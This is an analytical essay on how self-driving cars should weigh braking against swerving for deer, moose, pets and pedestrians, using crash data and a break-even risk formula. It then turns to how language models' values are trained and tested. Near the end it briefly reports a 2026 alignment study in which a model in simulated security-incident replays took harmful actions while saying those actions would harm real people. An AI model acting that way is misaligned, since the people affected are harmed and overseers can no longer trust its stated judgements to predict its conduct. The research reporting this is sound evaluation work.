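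Cars have also become less likely to spin. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to correct the car's path when it isn't going where the driver is steering. When NHTSA made the system compulsory on new light vehicles, with full effect from the 2012 model year, the agency estimated that it would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in SUVs. Stability control can't create grip, and a car that is going too fast for a bend or is steered towards a tree will still leave the road. But its spread weakens older evidence against swerving, such as the CDC's estimate that 13,300 people a year were hurt while swerving round animals. That estimate dates from 2001 and 2002, when few cars on the road had the system.

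### What drivers do, and what happens to them

Estimates of how often drivers brake, steer or do nothing differ between police records and in-car cameras. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) discusses Kaplan and Prato's analysis of US police data, which found that drivers took no avoiding action in 68% of crashes. Braking was the next most common response, followed by steering and then both together. Sarkar and colleagues doubt the 68% figure because police learn about manoeuvres from witnesses and skid marks, and researchers using such records have had to leave more than 60% of drivers' responses as "unknown". In studies with cameras in the cars, most drivers who crash have braked, steered or done both.

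The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), the largest American naturalistic driving study, put cameras, radar and other instruments in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers and recorded nearly 40 million miles of ordinary driving. Sarkar and colleagues analysed 286 events from it in which a driver who had been travelling at more than 54 km/h hit or nearly hit the car ahead. The driver mainly braked in 255 of them (89%) and mainly steered in 31 (11%). The researchers judged that 180 of the drivers had a feasible escape path, so at most 17% of those drivers (31 of 180) took it.

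The 286 events show what drivers tend to do, but not which manoeuvre works better. All but eight were near-crashes, so nearly everyone in the sample avoided a collision whichever way they responded. The sample also excludes drivers who steered away early enough to prevent a near-crash.

*Understanding crashes involving roadway objects with SHRP 2 naturalistic driving study data* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined crashes with animals, debris and roadside objects, which are closer to the case of the deer. It found that "avoiding animal or other vehicle" had an odds ratio of 38 for crash occurrence. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This is a strong association, but it does not by itself show that swerving makes a crash 38 times as likely.

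*Understanding Crashes Involving Roadway Objects with SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,029 crashes and 610 near-crashes with 1,050 "baseline" events from normal driving. This comparison cannot show whether swerving helps, because drivers who swerve to avoid something are already in danger, while in most normal driving there is nothing to avoid. People taking heart medicine likewise have more heart attacks than people who take none, because they were already at higher risk. To find out, researchers would have to compare drivers who swerved around a deer with drivers who met one at the same distance and only braked.

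Near-crashes complicate the ratio further, because a driver who swerved sharply and missed the deer may have been counted with those who crashed. The ratio is also unstable when a behaviour is very rare in normal driving. Suppose that 82 of the 1,639 crashes and near-crashes involved avoidance. The unadjusted odds ratio would be 55 if one baseline event involved it and 28 if two did. The figure of 38 is good evidence that evasive manoeuvres are associated with crashes and near-crashes, but it does not show whether the manoeuvres were the right choice.

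In the full account, drivers responded safely in most of the events, especially when the obstacle was an animal or debris on the road. They did best when the safe response was to brake, and made more mistakes when it was to steer left or accelerate. On American roads, left is usually towards the oncoming lane. Part of the danger of swerving in records of human driving therefore comes from people turning the wrong way or failing to turn when they should have, and better software might avoid these mistakes.

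### The traffic behind

Hard braking has a victim of its own in the car that is following too closely. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h with a one-second gap, which is 25 metres. The leader brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. While both are braking, the difference between their speeds stays constant, at

$$\Delta v = 7 \times 1.5 = 10.5 \text{ m/s} \approx 38 \text{ km/h}$$

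The cars collide at that difference in speed about three seconds after the leader begins to brake. If they weigh the same, each car's speed changes by about 19 km/h. That fits Davnall's claim that nose-to-tail collisions are comparatively mild, though she adds that whiplash can be severe. If a 15-tonne truck were following instead of a car, the collision would change the leader's speed by about 34 km/h, even if the truck braked as hard as a car.

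US crash totals are also consistent with her view. Sarkar and colleagues report that rear-end crashes made up 32.4% of injury crashes in 2015 but only 6.8% of fatal ones.

The leader can prevent the collision by braking less hard. If it slows at 4 metres per second squared, the same follower stops with room to spare. But the leader now needs 78 metres to stop instead of 45, and it is still travelling at 59 km/h at the point where hard braking would have stopped it. Gentler braking is therefore much the better choice if the obstacle is an empty cardboard box, but much the worse one if it is a child. A car that always brakes as hard as possible doesn't have to tell them apart, but it will cause some rear-end crashes just to avoid hitting boxes.

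If the following car in the example had automatic emergency braking that responded in half a second, it would stop without touching the car ahead. German insurers have some evidence that such systems work on real roads. In UDV's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), collisions with a vehicle moving or waiting ahead made up 12.5% of accidents in which every car had automatic braking and about 25% of those in which none did.

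These figures are shares of accidents, so they do not directly measure how many collisions automatic braking prevents. If it had no effect on other kinds of accident, the figures would imply about 57% fewer collisions with the vehicle ahead. If it prevented some of the others too, the true reduction would be larger. However, the group with automatic braking contained only 160 accidents, about 20 of which were collisions with the vehicle ahead, and its cars were probably newer. The database also leaves out accidents in which nobody was hurt and those that cost less than €15,000. UDV cites an estimate that up to 28% of cars in Germany had active braking systems in 2023. The EU has required automatic braking in new cars since July 2024, so the risk of being hit from behind after a hard stop should fall as old cars leave the road.

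A stopped car is also an obstacle, and the driver who hits it may have been far away when it braked. It is hard to measure how often this happens. Highway agencies usually look for secondary crashes by linking collisions that happen close together in time and place. A wide window includes coincidences, and a narrow one misses collisions at the tail of a long queue. This method also gives a rate per earlier crash, while a planner needs a rate per hard stop, including stops that leave no police record, such as those for deer that ran off unharmed.

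The Californian reports on self-driving cars have the same gap. Many describe a stopped car hit from behind, but Alam and colleagues classed only 23 of the 970 as involving a stop for an obstruction or because of uncertainty. That count is unreliable because the movements their software extracted were inconsistent in 71% of the reports. Nobody can calculate the crash risk of such stops without also knowing how many thousands of them ended without a crash.

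Swerving can also cause further collisions. The driver who swerved behind the braking Waymo in Los Angeles, for example, hit the dog that the Waymo had braked for. A comparison would be biased towards swerving if it counted every collision behind a car that brakes, but only what the car itself hits when it swerves.

### How far human records apply to machines

Tyre grip limits a driving system just as it limits a person. Injury curves also mostly apply to both, since a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is no safer when software is driving. But how often evasive manoeuvres go wrong can differ, because that depends on when the driver notices the danger, what the driver knows about the surroundings, and how well the driver controls the car.

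Faster reactions improve both braking and swerving, but not equally. At 90 km/h with a deer 30 metres ahead, a slow human driver has no time to choose between them. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds can brake to 63 km/h before reaching the deer or, if there is room, try to swerve around it. Faster reactions therefore create forced choices that human drivers seldom have time to face, and crash records contain almost no examples of people making them.

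Whether the system reacts sooner depends on what it can see. Li and colleagues also tested how early image-recognition software could have detected the obstacles in SHRP 2 videos. They compare "reaction times", apparently meaning the time left before impact, since they treat a shorter time as a sign of shorter range. If so, the software detected fixed objects later than people did in many cases, but animals at least as early. The study used footage from the cameras in SHRP 2 cars, which are now old, and modern self-driving cars also have radar and usually lidar, so the result doesn't reliably show whether current systems detect obstacles earlier or later than people do.

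A car's sensors cannot see through a parked van. Czarnecki (2026), in *Public Crash Video Evidence for Adapting Euro NCAP Intersection Scenarios*, examined 100 videos of crashes at North American junctions. In 24 of the 41 crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, something blocked the view, and in half of those 24 the gap was much tighter than in the European test. People post dramatic crashes, so these shares may not be typical. But where the view is blocked, even a car that reacts in a tenth of a second has only the distance the gap allows to brake or swerve, so approaching more slowly would help it more than choosing a better manoeuvre.

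A self-driving car has an advantage over a human driver in knowing what is around it. Drivers who swerve have often not checked their mirrors, whereas the car can constantly track the next lane and the vehicle behind. It could brake fully on an empty road and a little less with a truck close behind, or rule out a swerve before the emergency began because the next lane was occupied. This answers part of Davnall's objection that the car would need to gather too much information, because tracking nearby vehicles does not require personal details such as criminal records.

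Steering skill is harder to judge. Euro NCAP, Europe's safety rating programme for new cars, now assesses automatic emergency steering as well as automatic braking, according to Czarnecki. The US programme tests automatic braking for vehicles ahead and for pedestrians. A good result in a steering test would show that a car can move round a target when the next lane is known to be clear, but not how often it swerves for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, or what it does when the verge is softer than it looked. To measure these things, testers would have to run the same obstacle many times with braking alone and with steering, on wet and dry surfaces, and record where the car ended up as well as whether it missed the obstacle.

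Records from cars with driver assistance are an imperfect substitute for records from driverless cars, because the driver and the software can interfere with each other. UDV lists a driver's steering among the things that can override automatic braking. A driver who swerves may therefore switch off the braking that would have slowed the car, and crash harder than if either the person or the machine had acted alone. A driverless car can coordinate braking and steering, including how much of the tires' grip each one uses.

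Waymo's low count of single-vehicle injury crashes doesn't show how often its cars swerve to avoid something, or how well they do it. The company could settle both questions by publishing every instance of hard evasive steering, with the speed, road surface and outcome, including the many times the car hit nothing.

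## What crash data leave undecided, shown in one worked case

If Waymo published data on every hard swerve, a planner could estimate how often swerving ends in a crash. The data still wouldn't determine how much each kind of crash matters, or whether the life of an animal in the road matters at all. An example helps to separate these questions of value from the question of how often crashes happen.

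A self-driving car is travelling at 90 km/h when its sensors detect an animal standing in its lane 35 metres ahead. If it stays in its lane and immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the animal at about 42 km/h. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane. The verge on the other side has just enough room to get round the animal, but it is lined with utility poles. A full swerve takes about 32 of the 35 metres, which leaves the car only about an eighth of a second to choose, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should weigh the risks.

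### The break-even probability

The simplest version counts only human deaths. Let *r* be the chance that hitting the animal kills someone, *p* the chance that swerving leads to a follow-on impact with a pole, and *k* the chance that such an impact kills someone. Staying in lane then carries an expected harm of *r* deaths, and swerving carries *p* × *k*. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

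$$p^* = \frac{r}{k}$$

The car should swerve if the real chance of hitting a pole is below *p*\* and brake in its lane if the chance is higher.

In the Maine records, *r* is about 1 in 5,000 for a deer, based on the counts in Medical Xpress, and 1 in 271 for a moose, based on the counts by Clark and colleagues. A figure for *k* comes from the Transportation Research Board's *Engineer's Manual RSAP*, which documents a program that highway engineers use to judge whether roadside safety measures are worth their cost. The manual lists 531 reported crashes into utility poles on Maine roads with a 55 mph (89 km/h) limit between 1994 and 1998. Seven of them, or 1.3%, killed someone.

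The break-even probability is therefore about 1.5% for a deer and 28% for a moose. If the planner estimates a 5% chance of hitting a pole, it should hit the deer but swerve around the moose.

The answer also depends on what stands beside the road. The manual rates roadside hazards by the average severity of crashes into them. If the chance of death rises in proportion to those ratings, the break-even probabilities are:

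| What the car might hit or do after swerving | Deer | Moose |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a bridge pier | 0.3% | 5% |
| Hit a utility pole | 1.5% | 28% |
| Roll over | 2% | 39% |
| Hit a fence | 8% | over 100% |
| Hit a steel guardrail | 10% | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means swerving is better even if the car is certain to hit the object. These differences are factual, and the car could get most of them from a good map.

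### Deaths, injuries and repair bills

Counting only deaths is a value judgement, since it gives no weight to injuries, even a broken spine. The manual has a measure that includes injuries, and for the Maine pole crashes it comes to 0.0205. This is the average cost of a crash divided by the cost of a fatal one, not a 2% chance of death. The underlying federal figures are $2.6 million for a fatal crash and $180,000 for one with a serious injury, so about 14 serious-injury crashes count as much as one fatal crash. An engineer who used 0.0205 for the pole but counted only deaths for the deer would bias the car towards braking.

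A fair comparison uses the same cost estimates for pole crashes and animal crashes. Under the newer federal costs in Maine's crash reports, the average pole crash costs about $219,000, hitting a deer costs $16,000, and hitting a moose costs $63,000. The break-even probability barely changes for the moose, at 29%, but rises to about 7% for the deer. Most of that rise comes from repair bills, because hitting a deer nearly always damages the car. Leaving out crashes in which nobody was hurt brings the deer probability back down to just under 3%.

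At a 5% chance of hitting a pole, then, the car should swerve around the deer if repair bills count in full and brake if they don't, even though the estimated danger is the same in both cases.

### A value for the deer's life

So far the deer's death has counted for nothing. Let *w* be the weight of the animal's life as a fraction of a human life. If the collision would certainly kill the animal and swerving would certainly save it, the formula becomes

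$$p^* = \frac{r + w}{k}$$

If *w* is one thousandth and only deaths count, the break-even probability for a deer rises from 1.5% to 9%. The deer's life contributes five times as much to the result as the risk to the people in the car, because that risk is only 1 in 5,000. The same weight matters much less for a moose, raising the break-even probability from 28% to 36%.

If swerving carries a 5% chance of hitting a pole, it kills someone about once in 1,500 cases, compared with once in 5,000 for staying in lane. A fleet that always swerved would cause one extra human death for roughly every 2,200 deer it saved. People should accept that exchange only if they value a deer's life at more than 1/2,200 of a human life.

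Many people might agree in the abstract to give animals one thousandth the weight of humans, which sounds like a modest concession. They might feel differently about a car that endangers its passengers to save a deer, even though that policy follows from the weight they accepted.

### A 1% chance of a child

The car may also misidentify an object in the road. If there is a 1% chance that the object is a child, the car's decision depends on how likely a child is to die if hit at 42 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's curve for American pedestrians gives a risk of death of about 3% at that speed, but they left out anyone under 16.

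If we again count only human deaths, the expected harm of staying in lane is 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.0005. The break-even probability of hitting a pole rises from 1.5% to about 4%, so a car that estimates this probability at 5% should still brake in its lane. But if the car estimated a 98% chance that the object was a deer, instead of 99%, the break-even would be 6% and it should swerve. How well the car recognizes objects therefore matters as much as its ethics, and overestimating its confidence by one percentage point could lead it to make the wrong choice.

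The result also depends heavily on the 3%. If hitting a child were fatal one time in ten, a 1% chance of a child would raise the break-even to 9%, the same as giving the deer's life a weight of one thousandth. If it were always fatal, as in trolley-style surveys, the break-even would be 77%. Treating an uncertain injury as a certain death would therefore make the car swerve into danger far too readily.

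### How far to trust these rates

The death counts are so small that chance alone could put the break-even for a deer anywhere from about 0.6% to 4%. In Washington State, 4 of 214 reported pole crashes on 55 mph roads were fatal. Using that rate would lower the break-even to 1.1% for a deer and 20% for a moose.

Speed is a bigger problem for the moose estimate. The journalist Carolyn Crist reports that vehicle speed was generally the most important factor in deaths from moose collisions, and this car has slowed to 42 km/h. According to the manual, the severity of pole crashes rises with roughly the cube of the speed limit. If moose collisions followed the same pattern, and the recorded ones happened at an average of 80 km/h, the risk of death at 42 km/h would be about a seventh of the recorded risk. The break-even chance of hitting a pole would then fall from 28% to about 4%, so at a 5% chance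 the car should brake for the moose too. The case for a moose exception is therefore much weaker for a car that can brake hard before the impact.

Several other features of the records exaggerate the danger of staying in lane. The records include motorcycles and miss most minor deer strikes. As IIHS notes, many fatal animal crashes involve a second and worse impact, and some of those drivers may have swerved before hitting the animal. NEJM Clinician links driver impairment to higher odds of death, but alcohol would not impair a driving system. But the pole crashes date from the 1990s, when cars protected occupants less well, so 1.3% may be too high for a modern car. Swerving doesn't always save the animal, which may run the same way.

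The largest gap is the value of *p*. No published data show how safe swerves are, so we can't tell whether a swerve would be as safe as the formula requires.

### Can data supply values?

Critics of the actuarial approach say that facts about what happens cannot establish what ought to happen. The worked case supports them, because no number of crash reports could show whether a deer's life is worth one thousandth of a person's or nothing, or whether repair bills should count.

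But the data do show that the disagreement matters only when the chance of hitting a pole is between 1.5% and 9%. Below that range, the car should swerve even if the deer counts for nothing. Above it, the car should brake even if the deer counts for one thousandth of a person. Better data on swerving would show how common the cases in between are. If they are rare, the disagreement would matter much less in practice.

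Data can also correct factual mistakes that look like differences in values. According to the National Academies, earlier versions of the roadside program relied largely on subjective ratings of severity, which a later study found were too high. A designer who opposed every swerve because of such ratings might care about animals as much as anyone else.

Goodall expects the magnitudes to reflect society's preferences and does not claim that crash records supply values. The objection so understood does not refute risk management, but it does count against presenting such a planner's output as purely scientific.

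### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a number on one of these values. The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend on safety measures for each death it expects them to prevent. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

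The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table now runs to 2025, puts the current American figure at $14.2 million. The department uses it to judge whether regulations and investments are worth their cost. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes, which shows that it measures willingness to pay, not how much a person matters. Counting a deer as one thousandth of a person would mean valuing it at $14,200.

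In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that, in some of its analyses, doubled the value of reducing a risk to someone under 18. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The commission said that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. It also cited the risk of losing in court and the practice of other agencies.

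In the worked case, doubling the weight of a child's death would raise the break-even chance of hitting a pole from about 4% to 6%, so the car would swerve if that chance were 5%. If a car had used the commission's numbers, its emergency behaviour could have changed twice in two years because of a dispute about product safety rules.

Goodall warns against using the value of a statistical life when death is fairly certain. Paying the government's figure does not entitle anyone to kill a person, and most people would not consult it before rescuing trapped miners. Goodall suggests that the weight of a death should rise steeply as it becomes more likely. A car might then protect one person facing a 50% risk of death over 50 people facing a 1% risk each, although the expected harm is half a death in both cases.

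This would match how people feel about rescues, but a fleet that protected the one person even when 60 others would each face a 1% risk would kill more people overall. Rescuers also know which miners are trapped, while designers write their software before anyone knows who will be in the road, so they can't yet identify any victim. That is a reason to keep the linear formula when setting a policy. This reason will not persuade people who think the car owes something special to the person in front of it, and crash data can't show which view is right.

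The worked case mostly avoids this problem because its risks are small. A 1 in 5,000 chance of death is much closer to the risks the figure covers than to the risk a trapped miner faces.

### Who bears the risk

Adding up harm also leaves out who suffers it. In Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, minimising harm means always hitting the one with the helmet. If, to use invented numbers, the crash killed 20% of riders with helmets and 30% of those without, always choosing the helmeted rider would cause 20 deaths in 100 such crashes, while the fair policy of choosing at random would cause 25. But the fair policy could still save lives overall if targeting helmeted riders would lead people to stop wearing helmets, which also protect them in every other kind of crash.

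Lane position raises the same issue even without an emergency. Goodall describes a 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson in which a car on a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. People in small cars would bear this extra risk without being asked, even though the truck creates more of the danger.

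Following distance could have a similar effect. If self-driving cars leave more room behind the vehicles that do the most damage in a crash, they may hit small, cheap cars more often. Goodall points out that this could look like discrimination if the owners of those cars tend to be poor, even though the designers only wanted to improve safety.

Some of the people at risk also gain nothing from the journey. Goodall borrows seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. They include whether those exposed share the benefits, whether they have a say, and whether the decision-maker profits from risks to others. In the worked case, the passengers chose the trip and benefit from it, while the driver in the opposite lane neither chose it nor benefits. The company that wrote the software earns money from the risk to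 both.

This is a reason for the car to steer toward the verge rather than the opposite lane, even if the expected harm were the same. A planner could reflect this by counting risks to outsiders twice, which would halve the break-even probability for any swerve that endangers only them.

Goodall accepts these objections and treats them as reasons to improve risk management rather than abandon it. Designers can leave information about helmets out of the calculation and consider how vulnerable people are and whether they agreed to the risk. Goodall also thinks the public may accept the lane positioning if companies explain how the software distributes risk and justify it coherently.

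These replies count against the claim that risk management has to be unfair, but making them means conceding that minimising expected harm is not enough. Every correction needs a weight, and most allow some extra total harm for a fairer distribution. Publishing the weights would let people in small cars object, but they would be no safer unless someone then changed the software.

### What one cat's death cost

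Insurance claims don't record every harm. When a Waymo ran over KitKat, the car's passengers were unhurt, and a claims database would probably have no record of it. The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) reports that over the next three weeks, neighbours built a shrine and a city supervisor proposed a resolution asking the state to let local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate where they live.

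Human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year without such a response. That week, the city's animal control agency had 12 dead cats in its cooler, all thought to have been recently killed by cars, and none seems to have made the news. Human drivers also killed 43 people in the city the year before, while Waymo's cars killed nobody.

The reaction is therefore a poor measure of how much a cat's life is worth, since life mattered as much to the other 12 cats as it did to KitKat. A planner that used public anger as its measure would protect well-known animals and ignore strays. Some of the anger was also about other issues. The supervisor, Jackie Fielder, complained that nobody in a driverless car can be held accountable, and other critics mentioned jobs and public transport.

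Two of the accident's consequences should count. The grief of people who knew the cat is a harm to them, so a full account of expected harm would include it, as it would for any pet. Loss of trust also matters if it delays cars that would save lives, though voter support for Waymo had risen from 44% to 67% in the two years before the accident, and it is unclear whether the cat's death changed that. A company can reasonably take extra care around animals to avoid such a backlash. It should keep that reason separate from the weight its planner gives the animal itself, so that an auditor can distinguish concern for cats from concern about publicity.

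KitKat's case also requires a far less precise estimate of the animal's worth than the deer's. Goodall cites an official value of $13.30 for an hour of a passenger's time, which makes a five-second wait worth about two cents. If there were even a 1% chance that the cat was still under the car, waiting would be justified for anyone who valued its life at more than $2. People who disagree enormously about the worth of animals could therefore agree that the car should have waited.

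### Where the missing values could come from

Existing surveys don't show how much weight people give a deer's life. The Moral Machine does not show how strongly players prefer people to pets or, according to an article in The Conversation, how strongly they prefer some human victims to others. Researchers could ask about risk directly, for instance by telling people how many deer a policy would save for each extra human death and asking whether they would accept it. The answers would show what people will accept, though perhaps not why.

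Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, gives a reason not to ask about individual crashes. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, because throwing the switch and pushing the man seem alike in every way that matters morally, yet most people accept only the first. Philosophers have long looked for a hidden moral difference, but Königs thinks it more likely that people's intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant. He concludes that designers should rely on more general judgements. On that advice, the public should be asked how much risk a car may add for its passengers to spare an animal, rather than whether it should swerve for this deer.

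General principles can also mislead people. "Minimise total harm" sounds right until people consider the single case of the helmeted motorcyclist. Designers probably need to check judgements about principles and judgements about cases against each other, and to be most suspicious of reactions to vivid details that should not matter.

The law is more useful for ruling out options than for setting numbers. German law forbids a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics, which would presumably rule out giving a child's life double weight. The country's ethics commission put people's safety above animals, which suggests a very low weight for the deer, but it did not say how small a risk to people must be before a car may accept it. Most people do accept some extra risk, for example by driving faster to save time.

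Animal ethics offers conflicting accounts of what the weight should depend on. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that equal suffering deserves equal consideration whatever the species, so the weight would depend on how much pain the collision causes and what future the animal loses. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), gave many animals strong rights but still thought it right to throw a dog, or even a million dogs, out of an overloaded lifeboat to save a person. Someone who applied that view to cars would use the deer's life only to break ties. Neither theory yields a figure like one thousandth without further assumptions about deer.

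The Conversation's article favours democratic deliberation, in which people debate the options and justify their choices to one another, over surveys that ask them to pick a victim. This suits the worked case well, because a citizens' assembly could consider the exchange of 2,200 deer for one person, hear from drivers, engineers and animal advocates, and choose a weight or a maximum added risk. The assembly might not reach agreement, and others would have to speak for the deer. But its members would know what they were choosing, unlike respondents to a trolley-style survey.

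### What the three views would tell the car to do

People who would follow surveys can program the car to protect children first and animals last, but they have no tested answer for whether it should swerve to avoid a deer at a 5% risk of hitting a pole. Meder and colleagues found that people prefer a car to stay in its lane, but swerving in those scenarios endangered a bystander.

People who would minimise expected harm can give the car a definite instruction once someone has decided how much each harm counts. If only human deaths count, the car should swerve around a deer when the chance of hitting a pole is below 1.5%. If the deer's life counts for one thousandth of a person's, that limit rises to 9%. For a moose, the limit is between 4% and 28%, depending on how much the lower impact speed helps.

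Supporters of fixed rules disagree among themselves. Davnall would have the car brake in a straight line whether the shape is a deer, a moose or a child. D'Amato and colleagues might let it use the verge, only if it expected to pass without hitting anything. Lawlor would let it swerve if that endangered nobody else, which leaves open how much danger its own passengers should accept.

Under all three views, the car should brake hard at once if it stays in its lane, and should not steer towards the oncoming car to save an animal. All three could also support the conclusion that it should have been going more slowly. At 79 km/h, it would have stopped just short of the animal without having to choose. Driving at 80 instead of 90 costs a passenger 50 seconds over 10 km, or about 18 cents at the official value of time. If a deer strike costs $16,000, slowing down would pay for itself on any road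 where it prevented at least one strike per 870,000 km or so driven. That is a reason to slow down at dusk in November on a road with many deer, but not everywhere all year.

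## What this implies for specifying the values of AI systems

In the worked case, designers could change how a car treats a deer by editing one number. Large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have no such number. Developers shape these models' values through training, partly on people's judgements and partly on written principles. The British government's AI Security Institute uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it (AISI, 2026). Developers therefore have to decide how they intend a model to act, and they can use much the same kinds of evidence as a carmaker.

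### Learning from comparisons

A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the original model so its answers score higher.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the usual assumption that links choices to scores, which is that people usually pick the better option, and do so more reliably when it is much better. In its simplest form, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

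$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%. Developers work backwards from the raters' choices to the scores. Moral Machine players spared humans over pets about 79% of the time, so a reward model trained on those choices would put humans about 1.3 points ahead.

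The gap between two answers' reward model scores has the same weakness as the survey result, because it reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much the choice matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer the answer with correct spelling, but only 60% prefer the answer without a dangerous mistake about a drug, because many raters miss the mistake. Good spelling would then be worth 4.6 points and avoiding the mistake only 0.4. Developers can hire doctors as raters or train a separate reward model for safety, but then they have to decide how much safety counts against everything else.

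Developers also pool raters who disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. What the model learns can depend on whether the developers included a third answer that nobody ranked first. The voting system built from Moral Machine answers avoided such reversals by averaging its voters into one model, but that model cannot represent two camps that disagree in this way.

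Another similarity is that raters judge consequences they will not experience. Someone who compares two pieces of medical advice doesn't have to follow either.

But a rater judges what the model will produce, whereas a Moral Machine player judges a cartoon of a crash that the car may never face. Raters also usually apply stated criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters mostly report whether an answer meets a standard, not what they personally want.

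Developers can collect new comparisons at any time, but the model keeps what it learned from the old ones until they retrain it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this as optimising against a "static snapshot" of preferences while users and the world keep changing.

### Language models and the Moral Machine

Some researchers have tested whether language models can predict what people chose in the Moral Machine. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a benchmark from 20 datasets, one of which contains answers from 492,921 players to 2,073 Moral Machine questions. They told each model that it was a user of the website. Models tuned to follow instructions then had to estimate what percentage of users would choose each option. The score is, in essence,

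$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from the model's estimate to people's answers}}{\text{distance from an even split to people's answers}}\right)$$

If 80% of players would swerve and a model estimates 62%, the model is off by 18 percentage points. Guessing an even split would be off by 30, so the model's error is 40% smaller and it scores 40. For stability, Hu and colleagues average the even split's error over each dataset. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across the whole benchmark. Ten models scored below 0, so they were less accurate than guessing an even split every time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

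The models predicted opinions and self-descriptions better than choices in moral dilemmas or gambles. This shows that models predict some kinds of questionnaire better than others. Hu and colleagues take it as evidence of a gap between models' stated values and their actions, which goes too far because the Moral Machine only records what people clicked in a game.

Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. The effect changed from improvement to harm at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options. Most of the Moral Machine's nine average preferences are more evenly divided than that. Hu and colleagues explain that this training rewards a single best response, so the model gives too little weight to other responses.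 A developer who used such a model in place of a public survey could easily overestimate how much people agree.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, examined what models choose themselves. He gave 75 versions of language models 5,000 or 10,000 written dilemmas each, and calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. He then measured each model's distance from the human averages:

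$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the model's effect for attribute *i* and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the human one. Larger models tended to be closer to people. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. Takemoto concludes that larger models and those with extended reasoning would be more reliable in safety-critical uses.

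That conclusion assumes that the human averages are a good target. The figure of 0.58 for sparing humans over pets combines the choices of people who disagree, and a single model could match it only by sparing the pets in about a fifth of those dilemmas. Matching the human average on social status would mean favouring the rich.

Germany's rules show how far a defensible model could be from the target. Suppose a model closely follows the German ethics commission by always sparing humans over pets and ignoring age, gender, status and fitness, and it matches the players exactly on everything else. Its distance from the published averages would be about 0.76, which is about 71% of the distance for a model that chose at random (about 1.07).

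*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in early tests, models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. Refusing to say who should die may be a sensible response from a chatbot, but a car cannot refuse, because staying on course is also a choice. If researchers reword a question until a model answers it, they may learn little about how the model normally behaves.

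### Whether the answers predict conduct

Neither kind of test shows what a model does when it can act. A model has to know what people value in order to respect it, but successful fraudsters also have this knowledge, so having it doesn't show that a model will respect what people value.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that an AI model's actions can differ from its judgements. In simulated replays of a security incident, an Anthropic model frequently took harmful actions, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that those actions would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

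People also show a gap between their moral answers and their actions, but the drivers in Pradhan, Jeong and Ross's simulator had very little time and no brakes. A language model's gap may have a different cause, such as training that rewards good answers about ethics in some exercises and finished tasks in others. Whatever the cause, a high score on moral questions isn't enough to show how a model will treat people. A developer who wants to know that has to give the model tasks in which the harmful option is convenient and watch what it does.

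### Preferences as evidence rather than the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. People form preferences from their values, their reasons and what they know. Someone who prefers a certain medicine may change their mind on learning about a side effect, and an assistant that acted on the original preference would have served them badly.

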